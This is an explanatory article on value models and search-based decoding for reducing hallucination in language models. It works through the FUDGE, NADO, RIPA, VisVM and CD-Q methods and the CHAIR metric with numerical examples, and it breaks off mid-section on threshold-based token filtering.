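# Value models and search-based decoding for reducing hallucination in language models

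## Decoding, hallucination and the scoring model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, document or photograph, it produces an answer one small piece at a time. The answer usually reads well whether or not it is true. Researchers call the false or unsupported parts hallucinations. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the word for content that is factually wrong, contradicts itself or has no reliable basis.

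Many remedies for hallucination train the model further. Guided decoding leaves the model unchanged and intervenes while it generates text. The language model, called the *generator*, proposes several continuations, a second model, called the *scorer*, scores each one, and the best-scoring one is kept. Some scorers judge the text written so far, while others, called value models, try to predict how the finished text will turn out.

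### How a language model picks the next word

The generator works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes the input together with everything written so far (the *prefix*) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. One token goes onto the end of the prefix and the calculation starts again, until the model produces a special token that ends the text. With x as the input, the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

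P(w1 … wT | x) = P(w1 | x) × P(w2 | x, w1) × … × P(wT | x, w1 … wT−1)

Decoding is the rule that turns these probabilities into a choice. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules in use, three of which matter here.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it can miss a more probable text that starts with a less probable token. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best token after A has only 0.3 while the best one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a two-token text with probability 0.18, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

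Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable unfinished texts (the beams), extends them all, and returns the most probable one at the end. Two beams would be enough to find the 0.36 text above. With longer texts, beam search can still miss the most probable one.

Temperature sampling divides the model's raw token scores by a temperature t, converts them to probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A low t sharpens the distribution and a high t flattens it. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% when t is 1, they have about 94% and 6% when t is 0.5, and 67% and 33% when t is 2. As t approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Two common variants, top-k and top-p sampling, remove improbable tokens before the draw. Guided decoding needs this randomness to produce different candidates for the scorer to choose between.

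### Why probable text can be false

None of these rules checks the text against the world. Language models learn to predict text, and in doing so, as Lamba and colleagues put it, they learn statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. Plates of food appear with forks in the training text, so "fork" is a probable word in a caption about a plate of food, even when the photograph shows no fork.

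That example comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They trained one model to predict words from the image alone and another to predict them from the preceding words alone, then compared both models' predictions with the captioning systems' mistakes. For the plate, the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. The captioning systems that hallucinated more also tended to make the mistakes that the text model would predict.

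If more probable text were more likely to be true, searching harder for it should reduce hallucination, but the evidence is mixed at best. Rohrbach and colleagues found that beam search with a beam size of five generally reduced hallucination in captioning models with ordinary training, but in one model that they had tuned to a caption-quality metric, it raised the share of captions with a false object from 10.8% to 12.2%. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The share of captions with a false object was 48.9% with greedy decoding and 55.0% with 30 beams. However, the beam-search captions were about 13% longer, which gave them more chances to include an error, and the share of mentioned objects that were false hardly changed (15.1% against 15.7%). This suggests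 that the extra search didn't help, rather than that it did harm.

An error also affects the rest of the output, because every later token depends on it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this effect and tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and airline connections. The models gave their answer in the first token over 95% of the time. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, then justified this by factorising it as 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when shown them in isolation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models had the information to avoid these errors but produced them anyway because they fit a wrong first token.

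Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference, but asking the models to think step by step helped a lot, with a perfect score on the senator questions. Zhang and colleagues had picked questions that a model cannot settle in a single step, and the test depends on the model answering before it reasons, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use. But the step-by-step answers that were still wrong nearly always contained snowballed errors too, later in the reasoning.

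One proposed mechanism is word association. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes snowballing as a strengthening of links that the model learned in training. For example, once "Lion King" is in the text, "Elton John" becomes more likely, regardless of the question.

The best numbers for longer answers come from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint. Chakrabarti split long answers into separate claims, verified each one, and compared how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the ratio of the first rate to the second rises from 1.08 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 at 8 billion. The effect remains when the comparison uses only answers that contain both kinds of claim, so topics that are hard throughout don't fully explain it.

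The title makes this sound worse than it is, because larger models make fewer unsupported claims whether or not the previous claim was supported. Over the same range of sizes, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one falls from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying by the ratios shows that the chance after an unsupported claim also falls, from roughly 0.80 to roughly 0.50, though this improvement is much smaller. Unsupported claims also become more common later in an answer. On a set of long factual questions, they make up about 11% of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims at the start of its answers and about 28% at the end.

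Chakrabarti also tried to stop one unsupported claim from leading to another. A stronger model ran alongside the generator, and between an unsupported claim and the next claim, the method reduced the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the second errors, depending on the generator. Someone with access to the stronger model might reasonably use it to generate the text instead. Still, the result is decent evidence that changing token choices partway through a text can prevent later errors, which guided decoding relies on. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had speculated that keeping several continuations open might let a model escape a bad first token, but they could not test beam search because OpenAI's interface did not offer it.

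### What counts as a hallucination, and how to count it

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes failures of *factuality* from failures of *faithfulness*. Factuality is agreement with real-world facts, and faithfulness is agreement with the model's input, such as a document or an image. The paper also counts self-contradiction and departures from the user's instructions as failures of faithfulness, but the narrower sense is more useful here. In that sense, a summary is still faithful if it repeats a mistake in the original article, but unfaithful if it adds a fact from elsewhere, even a true one.

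Most of the measurements concern one failure of faithfulness, object hallucination, in which an image caption mentions something that is not in the picture. Researchers often measure it because a program can check captions against the object labels that human annotators have already added to large photograph collections. Mañas and colleagues say they chose the problem mainly because it is easy to evaluate automatically. Bai and colleagues also list false attributes (the blossoms are not pink) and false relations (nobody is standing around her), which are much harder to check by program.

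The standard measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It comes in two versions:

- CHAIRi = objects mentioned that are absent from the image ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

A program computes them by picking the object words out of the caption, mapping synonyms onto a common name ("player" becomes "person"), and comparing the resulting list with the objects that annotators outlined in the image or mentioned in their own captions. Lower scores are better for both versions.

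Rohrbach and colleagues limited the check to the 80 object types outlined in COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. One of the example photographs in Mañas and colleagues shows an otter. The ordinary caption calls it a brown bear, and one of the guided captions calls it "possibly a beaver". Bears are among the 80 types and beavers are not, so CHAIR would penalise the first mistake and miss the second. CHAIR also treats every object as either present or absent. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that are clearly inconsistent with the image from those that might well be there but can't be confirmed from it.

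CHAIRs is sensitive to caption length. If every mentioned object had an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with three objects would contain an error 14% of the time and a caption with ten objects 40% of the time. This probably explains much of why the short captions of 2018 had rates between 7.4% and 17.7%, while LLaVA-1.5, which writes whole paragraphs, is near 49%. Recent work keeps the conditions similar. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows the usual protocol of asking for a detailed description, with a limit of 512 new tokens.

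Neither version of CHAIR notices what a caption leaves out. For that there is coverage, which many papers call recall:

- Coverage = objects correctly mentioned ÷ all objects really in the image

For example, a photograph contains 16 objects and its caption names 10, 2 of which are not in the photograph. One edit removes the 2 false objects from the caption, and a second edit then removes 5 of the true ones.

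| Caption | Objects named | Absent from image | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| Without the two false objects | 8 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Without five true objects as well | 3 | 0 | 0% | 19% |

The second caption is a real improvement. The third is clearly worse than the second, but CHAIRi gives them the same perfect score. This is why *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIR, to check that captions don't have fewer errors simply because they have less content. However, Bai and colleagues note that coverage is not a main concern of the field, because people notice false objects more readily than missing ones. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired users wanted captions they could rely on, while others wanted more detail.

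Text without an image needs other measures. *Claim-level precision* is the share of an answer's factual claims that evidence supports. Chakrabarti's support rate is one example. Precision depends heavily on the questions. The same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 65%, 75% and 37% on three different benchmarks, so a precision figure means little without the name of its test set. When the model has a source to work from, *groundedness* measures how much of the output that source supports, regardless of other evidence. Both measures share CHAIR's weakness, since an answer with one safe claim gets full marks for precision and a sentence copied straight from the source is perfectly grounded.

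### Reward models, value models and the loop they share

A *reward model* scores existing text, either a full answer or one step of it. A *value model* predicts from an unfinished text how good the finished one will be. The reward is a function r(prefix), while the value is an expectation over the generator's possible continuations, V(prefix) = E[quality of the finished text | prefix].

*Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the reward model and the value model disagree. The photograph shows a junction on a wet day, seen through a car windscreen. One candidate opening sentence for the caption describes a street intersection with traffic lights, and another describes a rainy day with an overcast sky. Both are accurate. The reward model, CLIP, which measures how well a sentence matches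 a picture, scored the intersection sentence higher, while the value model, VisVM, scored the rain sentence higher. Each model then guided the rest of its own caption. The CLIP-guided caption later got the colour of the lights wrong, and the VisVM-guided caption mentioned the raindrops that partly hid the street signs.

The example is a good illustration, but Wang and colleagues selected it, and the scorers also chose all the later sentences, so it cannot show how much the opening mattered. They also ran a cleaner test. For 500 images, each scorer picked one of the same six opening sentences, and greedy decoding produced the rest. CHAIRs was 31.6% after CLIP's choices and 30.9% after VisVM's, a difference of three or four captions in 500. CHAIRi was 5.7% and 5.3%, respectively. Using foresight to choose only the opening sentence appears to help little, though small advantages could add up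 in a full search, which repeats the choice at every sentence.

Value models may also be harder to reuse than reward models. A value is a forecast about a particular generator, so it may not hold for another one, and Wang and colleagues trained a new VisVM for each model they guided. Mañas and colleagues moved their reward models from LLaVA-1.5 to two other generators without retraining. The two kinds of model are less distinct in practice, because many methods take a reward model trained on complete answers and apply it to prefixes.

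Whatever the scorer, search-based decoding repeatedly proposes continuations, scores them and selects one to continue from. In Mañas and colleagues' version, the generator samples up to 30 candidates for the next sentence. The scorer rates each candidate together with the text before it, the highest-scoring one is added to that text, and the process repeats until the end token appears. Mañas and colleagues score at full stops because a fragment that breaks off mid-word can get a low score merely for looking malformed.

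Methods differ mainly in how much text the generator writes before each selection. It can write a single token, a sentence or so (*blockwise search*), or the complete answer. In the last case, called *best-of-N*, the generator writes N answers and the scorer selects once, keeping the top one. *Tree search* explores several steps ahead along different branches before choosing the next step. All of these methods can only select from what the generator writes, so if all 30 candidate sentences describe a bench that isn't in the picture, the selected sentence will too.

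Whether search-based decoding is worth using depends on how much computation it takes and whether it really reduces hallucination. Generating 30 candidates for every sentence produces about 30 times as much text as greedy decoding, and scoring them takes further computation. Hallucination may also just shift to problems that the usual measures miss, such as a wrong colour, a copied sentence, or a caption that no longer mentions most of the picture.

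## How a scorer learns to judge unfinished text

A value model is trained to predict a number. For a finished text, that number is the reward, which might be 1 if a source supports everything in the text and 0 if it doesn't. For an unfinished text, it is the average reward over the possible ways of completing the text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes those completions from the unguided generator.

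If the generator would finish a half-written caption without a false object 7 times out of 10, the half-written caption has a value of 0.7. Once the text is complete, its value is its reward.

Predicting the value lets a scorer guide text toward a requirement several words away. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) guided GPT-2, an early language model, to complete rhyming couplets whose second line had to have exactly ten syllables. One line had to rhyme with "fear". Writing "clear" after seven syllables would have placed the rhyme too early, so GPT-2 wrote "pretty" first and "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

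Researchers cannot calculate the value of a prefix exactly, because there are far too many possible endings to cover. They do have finished texts with labels, and they must decide what number to attach to each prefix in those texts.

Take a photograph of food with no fork in it and the caption "A bowl of broccoli and carrots with a fork on a table". Four training methods would attach these numbers to the caption's prefixes (the rollout figures are invented):

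| Training target | A bowl of broccoli | … and carrots | … with a fork | … on a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random truncation, one cut | unused | 0 | unused | unused |
| Whole-sequence label, copied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-error label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo rollouts | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Temporal-difference learning has no row because its targets change as the scorer trains.

### Copying the final label

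FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, trains a classifier on prefixes paired with the label of the finished text. Yang and Klein's general method uses every prefix of every training text, but for the couplets they took random stretches of roughly 10 to 30 syllables from 10 million GPT-2 texts and removed up to 10 syllables from the end of each.

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on keeping text faithful to a reference document, calls this random truncation and raises two objections. A single cut wastes data by using only part of each text. It can also remove the hallucination from a text that is still labeled as containing one, as in the first row of the table.

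*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes NADO, a method that samples texts from the generator, runs a yes/no check on each finished text, and labels every prefix of that text with the result. Choi and colleagues object that this labels harmless words as hallucinations. For example, the prefix "A bowl of broccoli" gets a 0 when the finished text fails the check, even though the prefix is accurate.

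That looks like a mistake, but it isn't one, provided that the generator wrote the texts. Suppose a prefix occurs in many sampled texts and a share v of them end well. The prefix then carries the label 1 in a share v of cases and the label 0 in the rest. If the scorer predicts p, its average cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no predictions, is

−v log p − (1 − v) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = v, the value of the prefix. Meng and colleagues derive this result for cross-entropy. Mudgal and colleagues prove a similar one for squared error, showing that under certain technical conditions, training on copied labels converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values. "A bowl of broccoli" should score below 1 if the generator tends to add a fork after it.

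The objection is therefore about noise, which still matters. A long prefix almost never occurs twice in the training data, so the scorer has to average over similar ones.

It also matters who wrote the texts used to train the scorer. To make translations more formal, Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier on a separate collection of formal and informal sentences. Meng and colleagues repeated the task with the same classifier as their yes/no check, but trained NADO on the translation model's own output. NADO scored 20.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, against 18.0 for FUDGE, and its formality score was slightly higher (0.54 against 0.51). Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to FUDGE's mismatched training text. This is plausible, but NADO's training also has an extra term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

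The value of a prefix must equal the average of the values one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If the next token is "and" with probability 0.6 and value 0.8, or "with" with probability 0.4 and value 0.3, the prefix's value must be 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. A trained scorer may not satisfy this rule, so NADO's extra term penalizes deviations from it.

Meng and colleagues show why the rule helps. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the true value, the KL divergence between ideal and actual guided text is below (2L + 2) ln δ for a text of L tokens. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the scorer also satisfies the rule, the limit is 2 ln δ, whatever the length. For a 100-token text and estimates within a factor of 1.1, the limits are about 19.3 and 0.19. Both are worst cases, and a penalty makes the scorer more consistent without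 guaranteeing that it satisfies the rule. In their experiments, which involved including given keywords in a sentence, the penalty mainly kept text quality from falling during longer training.

The scorer learns very little from copied labels when nearly all of them are the same. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DiNADO*, report that NADO's training signal vanishes when the wanted outcome is rare. To address this, Meng and colleagues sample from a partly trained guided model, which produces the wanted outcome more often, and weight each text by its probability under the unguided generator divided by its probability under the guided one. The weights keep the expected loss the same. Yang and Klein had practically no correct couplets in their GPT-2 texts, but they trained separate scorers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each with an easier label.

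Long factual answers are likely to have the same problem. If an answer makes 30 claims and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, only about 4% of such answers would be entirely right, so a yes/no label for the whole answer would nearly always be "no". The share of correct claims would still vary from answer to answer, so it would be a more informative reward.

### Marking the first error

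Choi and colleagues propose a different label, RIPA (Reward Inflection Point Approximation). It gives a 1 to every token before the first hallucinated one, and a 0 to that token and all later ones. They based the idea on the snowballing described by Zhang and colleagues, in which one false statement leads to more.

These labels require someone to know where each hallucination starts. Human annotation at that level of detail is difficult to obtain, so Choi and colleagues manufactured errors in two ways:

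- *Knowledge shuffle* keeps a genuine response but swaps its reference text for an unrelated one. Every token gets a 0.
- *Partial hallucination* also swaps the reference text, then cuts the response at a random point and has a language model write the rest at a temperature of 1.4. Only the new tokens get a 0.

The dialogue data combined 10,000 shuffled examples and 8,832 partial hallucinations with 20,000 genuine responses. For news summaries, where the article is both the input and the reference, the data contained 13,180 genuine examples and 12,811 false ones, all of them partial hallucinations.

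Both methods are crude. Knowledge shuffle labels even opening words like "Yes, I do" as hallucinated, which is the same fault that Choi and colleagues find in NADO. Partial hallucination assumes that the text goes wrong, and that it does so exactly at the cut. Choi and colleagues checked this with UniEval, an automatic evaluator. Its average score for agreement with the source fell from 0.88 to 0.36 in summaries but only from 0.95 to 0.63 in dialogue, so quite a few of the dialogue "hallucinations" may not be hallucinations.

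The high temperature also has a drawback. About 22% of the sampled tokens in dialogue and 32% in summaries were outside the generator's 50 most probable, the only ones the paper's guided decoding considers. RIPA classified held-out examples more accurately than truncation or copied labels, but those examples came from the same synthetic recipe.

RIPA's labels describe the text so far, which makes it closer to a reward model for prefixes than to a value model, although Choi and colleagues present it as an approximation of future groundedness. If the reward requires a text with no errors, 0 is the correct value after the first error. Before the first error, though, the label is 1 regardless of what comes next. "A bowl of broccoli and carrots" gets a 1 even if the generator wrongly adds a fork nine times out of ten. Choi and colleagues leave most of the lookahead to a tree search, and the combination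 produced better-grounded text than the earlier methods.

Once a text contains an error, RIPA gives every continuation a target of zero, whether it adds five more errors or none. These labels therefore don't train the scorer to rate better continuations higher, although a trained classifier's scores will still vary somewhat between continuations.

### Sampling endings and looking one step ahead

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to use Monte Carlo rollouts. The generator writes several endings from the prefix, a reward model scores each finished text, and the average score is the estimate. This estimate is correct on average for any reward, but noisy. With a yes/no reward and a true value of 0.5, a single rollout is always off by 0.5. The typical error falls to about 0.125 with 16 rollouts and 0.05 with 100.

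Reducing the noise takes a lot of computation. For a caption of eight sentences, running 16 rollouts after every sentence generates 448 extra sentences, 56 times the length of the caption. Choi and colleagues avoid full rollouts in their tree search because of the computation and the variance, and use the RIPA score of the unfinished text instead.

Copying a finished text's label to all of its prefixes is a form of the same method that requires less computation, with the rest of the text serving as a single rollout for each prefix. One finished text can label hundreds of prefixes this way, but all of those labels depend on the same ending, so an atypical ending affects them all.

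Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for an ending. It uses the model's own estimate one step later as a substitute. Wang and colleagues trained VisVM, their value model for image captions, this way, with one sentence as one step. If I is the image, yᵢ the current sentence and rᵢ its reward, the loss is

L = E[(rᵢ + γV(yᵢ₊₁, I) − V(yᵢ, I))²]

Training moves the value of the current sentence towards its own reward plus the value of the next sentence multiplied by a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The published formula has a minus sign in front, which is presumably a slip, since minimising it would maximise the errors. For the training data, the captioning model described each of 9,215 photographs five times, and Wang and colleagues split the descriptions into 378,000 samples of consecutive sentences.

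Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the generator offers two candidate sentences, each of which one more sentence will follow:

| Candidate | Its own reward | Reward of the next sentence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.48 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.532 |

A reward model that judges one sentence at a time picks A, and the value model picks B. The value model's choice depends on the discount, γ. The two candidates tie at γ = 0.25, and below that the value model also picks A.

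This method gets a training target from every pair of consecutive sentences without generating extra text, and its estimate for the next sentence already draws on many earlier examples. But early in training those estimates are little more than guesses, and their errors spread backwards from later sentences to earlier ones.

Mudgal and colleagues apply the idea to single tokens in a method called CD-Q. The reward arrives only at the end of the text, and there is no discount. For any prefix, the target is the average of the scorer's current values for all possible next tokens, weighted by the generator's probabilities. This uses NADO's consistency rule directly as the training target. CD-Q can learn from texts that the generator didn't write, but it needs the generator's probabilities for them.

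VisVM departs further from the definition of value because it predicts a discounted sum of sentence rewards rather than the reward of a finished caption. When rewards are positive, this sum grows with the number of sentences. At a discount of 0.9, two sentences that score 0.28 each add up to 0.53, and five add up to 1.15. A sentence could therefore get a high value just because a lot of text usually follows it. VisVM also receives only the image and the current sentence, so it cannot detect whether that sentence repeats or contradicts an earlier one.

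### Where the reward comes from

Even a value model that predicts its reward perfectly is only as good as that reward. VisVM's reward comes from CLIP, which turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Wang and colleagues chose CLIP partly for convenience, since it needs no human labels and the captioning model already uses it as its vision encoder.

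That convenience is risky because anything the encoder misses in the picture may be missing from both the caption and the score. CLIP also gives the whole sentence a single score, so one false detail may barely lower the score of an otherwise accurate sentence. When Wang and colleagues trained VisVM with SigLIP, a stronger model of the same type, the share of captions with a false object fell only from 26.2% to 25.6%, and coverage rose from 66.8% to 67.5%.

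Choi and colleagues use a fact-verification classifier that estimates the probability that a reference text supports a finished response. This reward measures faithfulness more closely than the others discussed here, but it doesn't measure whether the reference is true, so a response that repeats an error in the reference should score well. In the dialogue tests, the researchers also supplied the correct reference text each time, whereas a deployed system would have to find it.

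Many other value models learn from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A's reward is one point higher than answer B's, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Only differences matter, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, and scores from two reward models aren't comparable. The larger problem for reducing hallucination is that people also care about tone, detail and helpfulness, and may not notice a false date in a fluent answer. Preference data can target hallucination more directly if the comparisons focus on it. Mañas and colleagues trained one of their scorers on preference data.

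Wherever a scorer's training signal comes from, guided decoding can raise the score by exploiting shortcuts in that signal. Meng and colleagues suspected that their formality classifier reacted to small informal words like "hmm" and "gonna", and they found that NADO tended to fix those words. Removing them makes a translation only slightly more formal.

### The gap between training text and guided text

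Most of these methods train the scorer on text that the generator wrote without guidance. The scorer then guides the generator towards text the generator would rarely write unguided, and its estimates may be poor for such text because the training data contained few similar examples.

Guidance also changes the endings. Suppose that every ending of prefix X earns a reward of 0.6, while half the endings of prefix Y earn 1 and half earn 0. The unguided generator averages 0.6 from X and 0.5 from Y, so a value model trained on its text ranks X higher. But if a scorer can pick the best of four endings, Y is the better choice, because it yields a perfect ending about 94% of the time.

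Mudgal and colleagues prove that the value under the unguided generator is the right one for their objective, but that objective counts only the gain from choosing the next token well when the unguided generator writes everything after it. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims for the value under the best possible guided generator. Nobody can sample from that generator, so the method approaches it in rounds. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Iterative Value Function Optimization*.

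In the first round, the unguided generator writes four texts for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and every prefix gets the final reward of its text. A language model with 1 billion parameters, the value model, learns to predict these rewards from the prefixes. In the second round, the value model guides the generator as it writes four new texts per prompt, and training continues on these texts and their rewards. NADO can also sample from a partly trained guided model, but it weights the samples so that the target is still the value under unguided generation. Liu and colleagues leave out these weights, so the target moves towards the value under guided generation.

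The tests of the method used a 3-billion-parameter generator for summaries of Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter generator for multi-turn dialogue. All the scorers in the table guided the same kind of blockwise search, which kept several candidate texts at once. The figures are average rewards and are comparable only within a column.

| Scorer | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model applied directly to prefixes (ARGS) | 3.55 | 2.1 |
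| Copied labels (FUDGE) | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Temporal-difference learning (VAS) | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, both rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The unguided summaries averaged 3.2. Most of the improvement in summarisation came from having a trained value model at all, and the second round added 0.05. In dialogue, the second round added 0.3, more than the difference between any two of the other value models. A third round raised the dialogue reward slightly, to 3.15.

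The second round also adds training data, which could in principle explain the dialogue result alone, without guidance. This seems unlikely, because a fifth unguided text per prompt brought little improvement over four.

A test of stronger guidance gives better evidence for the gap. With token-by-token guidance on the summaries, the rewards from ARGS, FUDGE and VAS began to fall once the KL divergence from the unguided generator passed about 0.4. The retrained value model reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8, while the others stayed below 3.2. FUDGE and VAS had learned to predict this reward, so a flaw in the reward can't explain the fall. Their predictions must have become less useful as the text moved away from their training data.

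Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each method's dialogue with the unguided generator's. GPT-4 preferred their method's dialogue 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for VAS, 64.9% for FUDGE and 72.5% for DPO, which retrains the generator on preferences. The test used 300 conversations, so the lead over DPO is fairly modest. They estimate that their two-round method took eight times as much training computation as FUDGE or VAS, and half as much as DPO.

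Liu and colleagues' value models also worked better with other generators than the definition of value would suggest. One trained on text from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average reward by 11.8 points when it guided that model, by 11.5 with a 1-billion-parameter model and by 12.8 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Mudgal and colleagues likewise report that their scorer worked on a generator it had not been trained for. Retraining for every new generator may therefore be less necessary than it seems, although all three Llama models belong to the same family, and Liu and colleagues did not train a separate value model for each size as a comparison.

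In one safety test, a mismatched scorer did slightly better than a matching one. Liu and colleagues trained one value model on text from a safety-trained Llama model and another on text from a version without its safeguards. They then used each to guide the safety-trained model's responses to 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The safety rate was 96.1% with the matching value model and 97.5% with the mismatched one, a small difference for a test of this size. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model without safeguards wrote more varied training text, in which case variety may matter as much as a close match.

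None of these tests measured hallucination. The rewards reflected general preferences, or safety in the last case, and one of the paper's examples shows how this differs from factual accuracy. Asked whether sharks have few bones, the guided model replied that most have a cartilaginous skeleton "with a few key bones", and that they "can't easily go extinct". Sharks have no bones, and many species are endangered. Wang and colleagues trained VisVM on unguided captions, and Choi and colleagues trained RIPA on genuine and synthetic responses, so both scorers may have the same gap between the text they were trained on and the guided text they score. These papers do not test whether retraining the scorers on guided text would reduce hallucination further.

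## Guiding the choice of each token

The most direct use of a value model is to adjust the generator's probabilities before it picks each token. A program can multiply each probability by a classifier's score, weight it by the exponential of the value, or throw out every token whose value is too low.

Suppose the generator has written "The bridge opened in" and the candidates for the next token are "1912", "1915" and "the early" (as in "the early twentieth century"), each treated as one token for simplicity. The value is the chance that the finished text will contain no hallucination. All the input numbers are invented.

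| | Generator's probability | Value | Multiplied | Exponential, strength 2 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1912" | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0 |
| "1915" | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| "the early" | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Average value | 0.46 | | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| KL divergence from the generator | 0 | | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The average value is the chance that the text will contain no hallucination if a rule picks this one token and the unguided generator writes the rest.

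### Multiplying by the classifier's probability

FUDGE, the method that Yang and Klein used for couplets, relies on Bayes' rule. Call a finished text good if it contains no hallucination. The generator supplies P(token | prefix), but someone who wants only good texts would rather sample from P(token | prefix, good). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(token | prefix, good) = P(token | prefix) × P(good | prefix + token) / P(good | prefix)

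The second factor is the value of the prefix with the new token attached, which FUDGE estimates with its classifier. Because the denominator is the same for every token, a program can multiply each token's probability under the generator by this value and rescale the products to add up to 1.

In the example, the products are 0.10, 0.24 and 0.12. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives 0.22, 0.52 and 0.26. The total is also the value of the prefix, because it averages the values of all the possible next tokens. A token gains probability if its value is above 0.46 and loses probability if it is below.

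With exact values, sampling this way would eliminate hallucination. Each step multiplies the probability of the text by the new value divided by the old one. Over a whole text the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value divided by the initial one. A text with a hallucination has a final value of 0, so it is never produced, and texts without hallucinations keep their relative frequencies.

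Real classifiers are not exact, and multiplying by their scores is especially sensitive to errors when the scores are very low. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 both mean that the text is almost certainly bad, but the rule doubles the odds of the first token relative to the second. This is a problem for RIPA because its scores after a first error probably differ mostly because of noise, which can then affect the choice of token.

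### Weighting by the exponential of the value

Mudgal and colleagues start from an explicit trade-off. They want new probabilities q for the next token that raise the expected value without moving far from the generator's probabilities p, because a large move could damage other qualities of the text. For each prefix, they maximise

λ × (Σ q(z) V(z) − V(prefix)) − Σ q(z) ln(q(z) / p(z))

Here z is a possible next token, and V(z) is the value of the prefix with z attached. The first term is the gain in value, and the second is the KL divergence from the generator. The strength λ sets how much divergence to accept for a given gain in value.

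To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each q(z), with a multiplier α to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

λV(z) − ln(q(z) / p(z)) − 1 − α = 0

Solving for q(z) gives p(z) × e^(λV(z)), divided by a constant that makes the total 1. With λ = 2, the three tokens in the example get factors of 1.49, 4.95 and 3.32, and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.51 and 0.23. Setting λ to 0 leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged. With λ = 5, "1915" rises to 0.75 and "the early" drops to 0.18, slightly below its original probability.

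Multiplication is a special case of this rule that uses the logarithm of the value and a strength of 1. The two rules differ most for tokens that are nearly certain to lead to a hallucination. Multiplication removes any token with a value of 0. When values lie between 0 and 1, the exponential rule at strength 2 changes the relative odds of two tokens by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so a token that leads to a hallucination can still be chosen if its original probability is high enough.

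The exponential rule works with scores that aren't probabilities. Adding the same number to every value doesn't change the token probabilities, so the rule can use a reward model trained on human preferences, where only differences between scores matter. Mudgal and colleagues used rewards for response length, for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for summary quality, none of which measures hallucination.

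### Discarding tokens below a threshold

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential rule is also the smallest change to the generator, measured by KL divergence, that raises the average value of the next token to a chosen level. In the example, raising the average to 0.60 requires a strength of about 2.

Their own method, value-filtered decoding, requires every token to reach the level, not just the average. It sets the probability of any token with a value below the threshold c to zero and rescales the rest:

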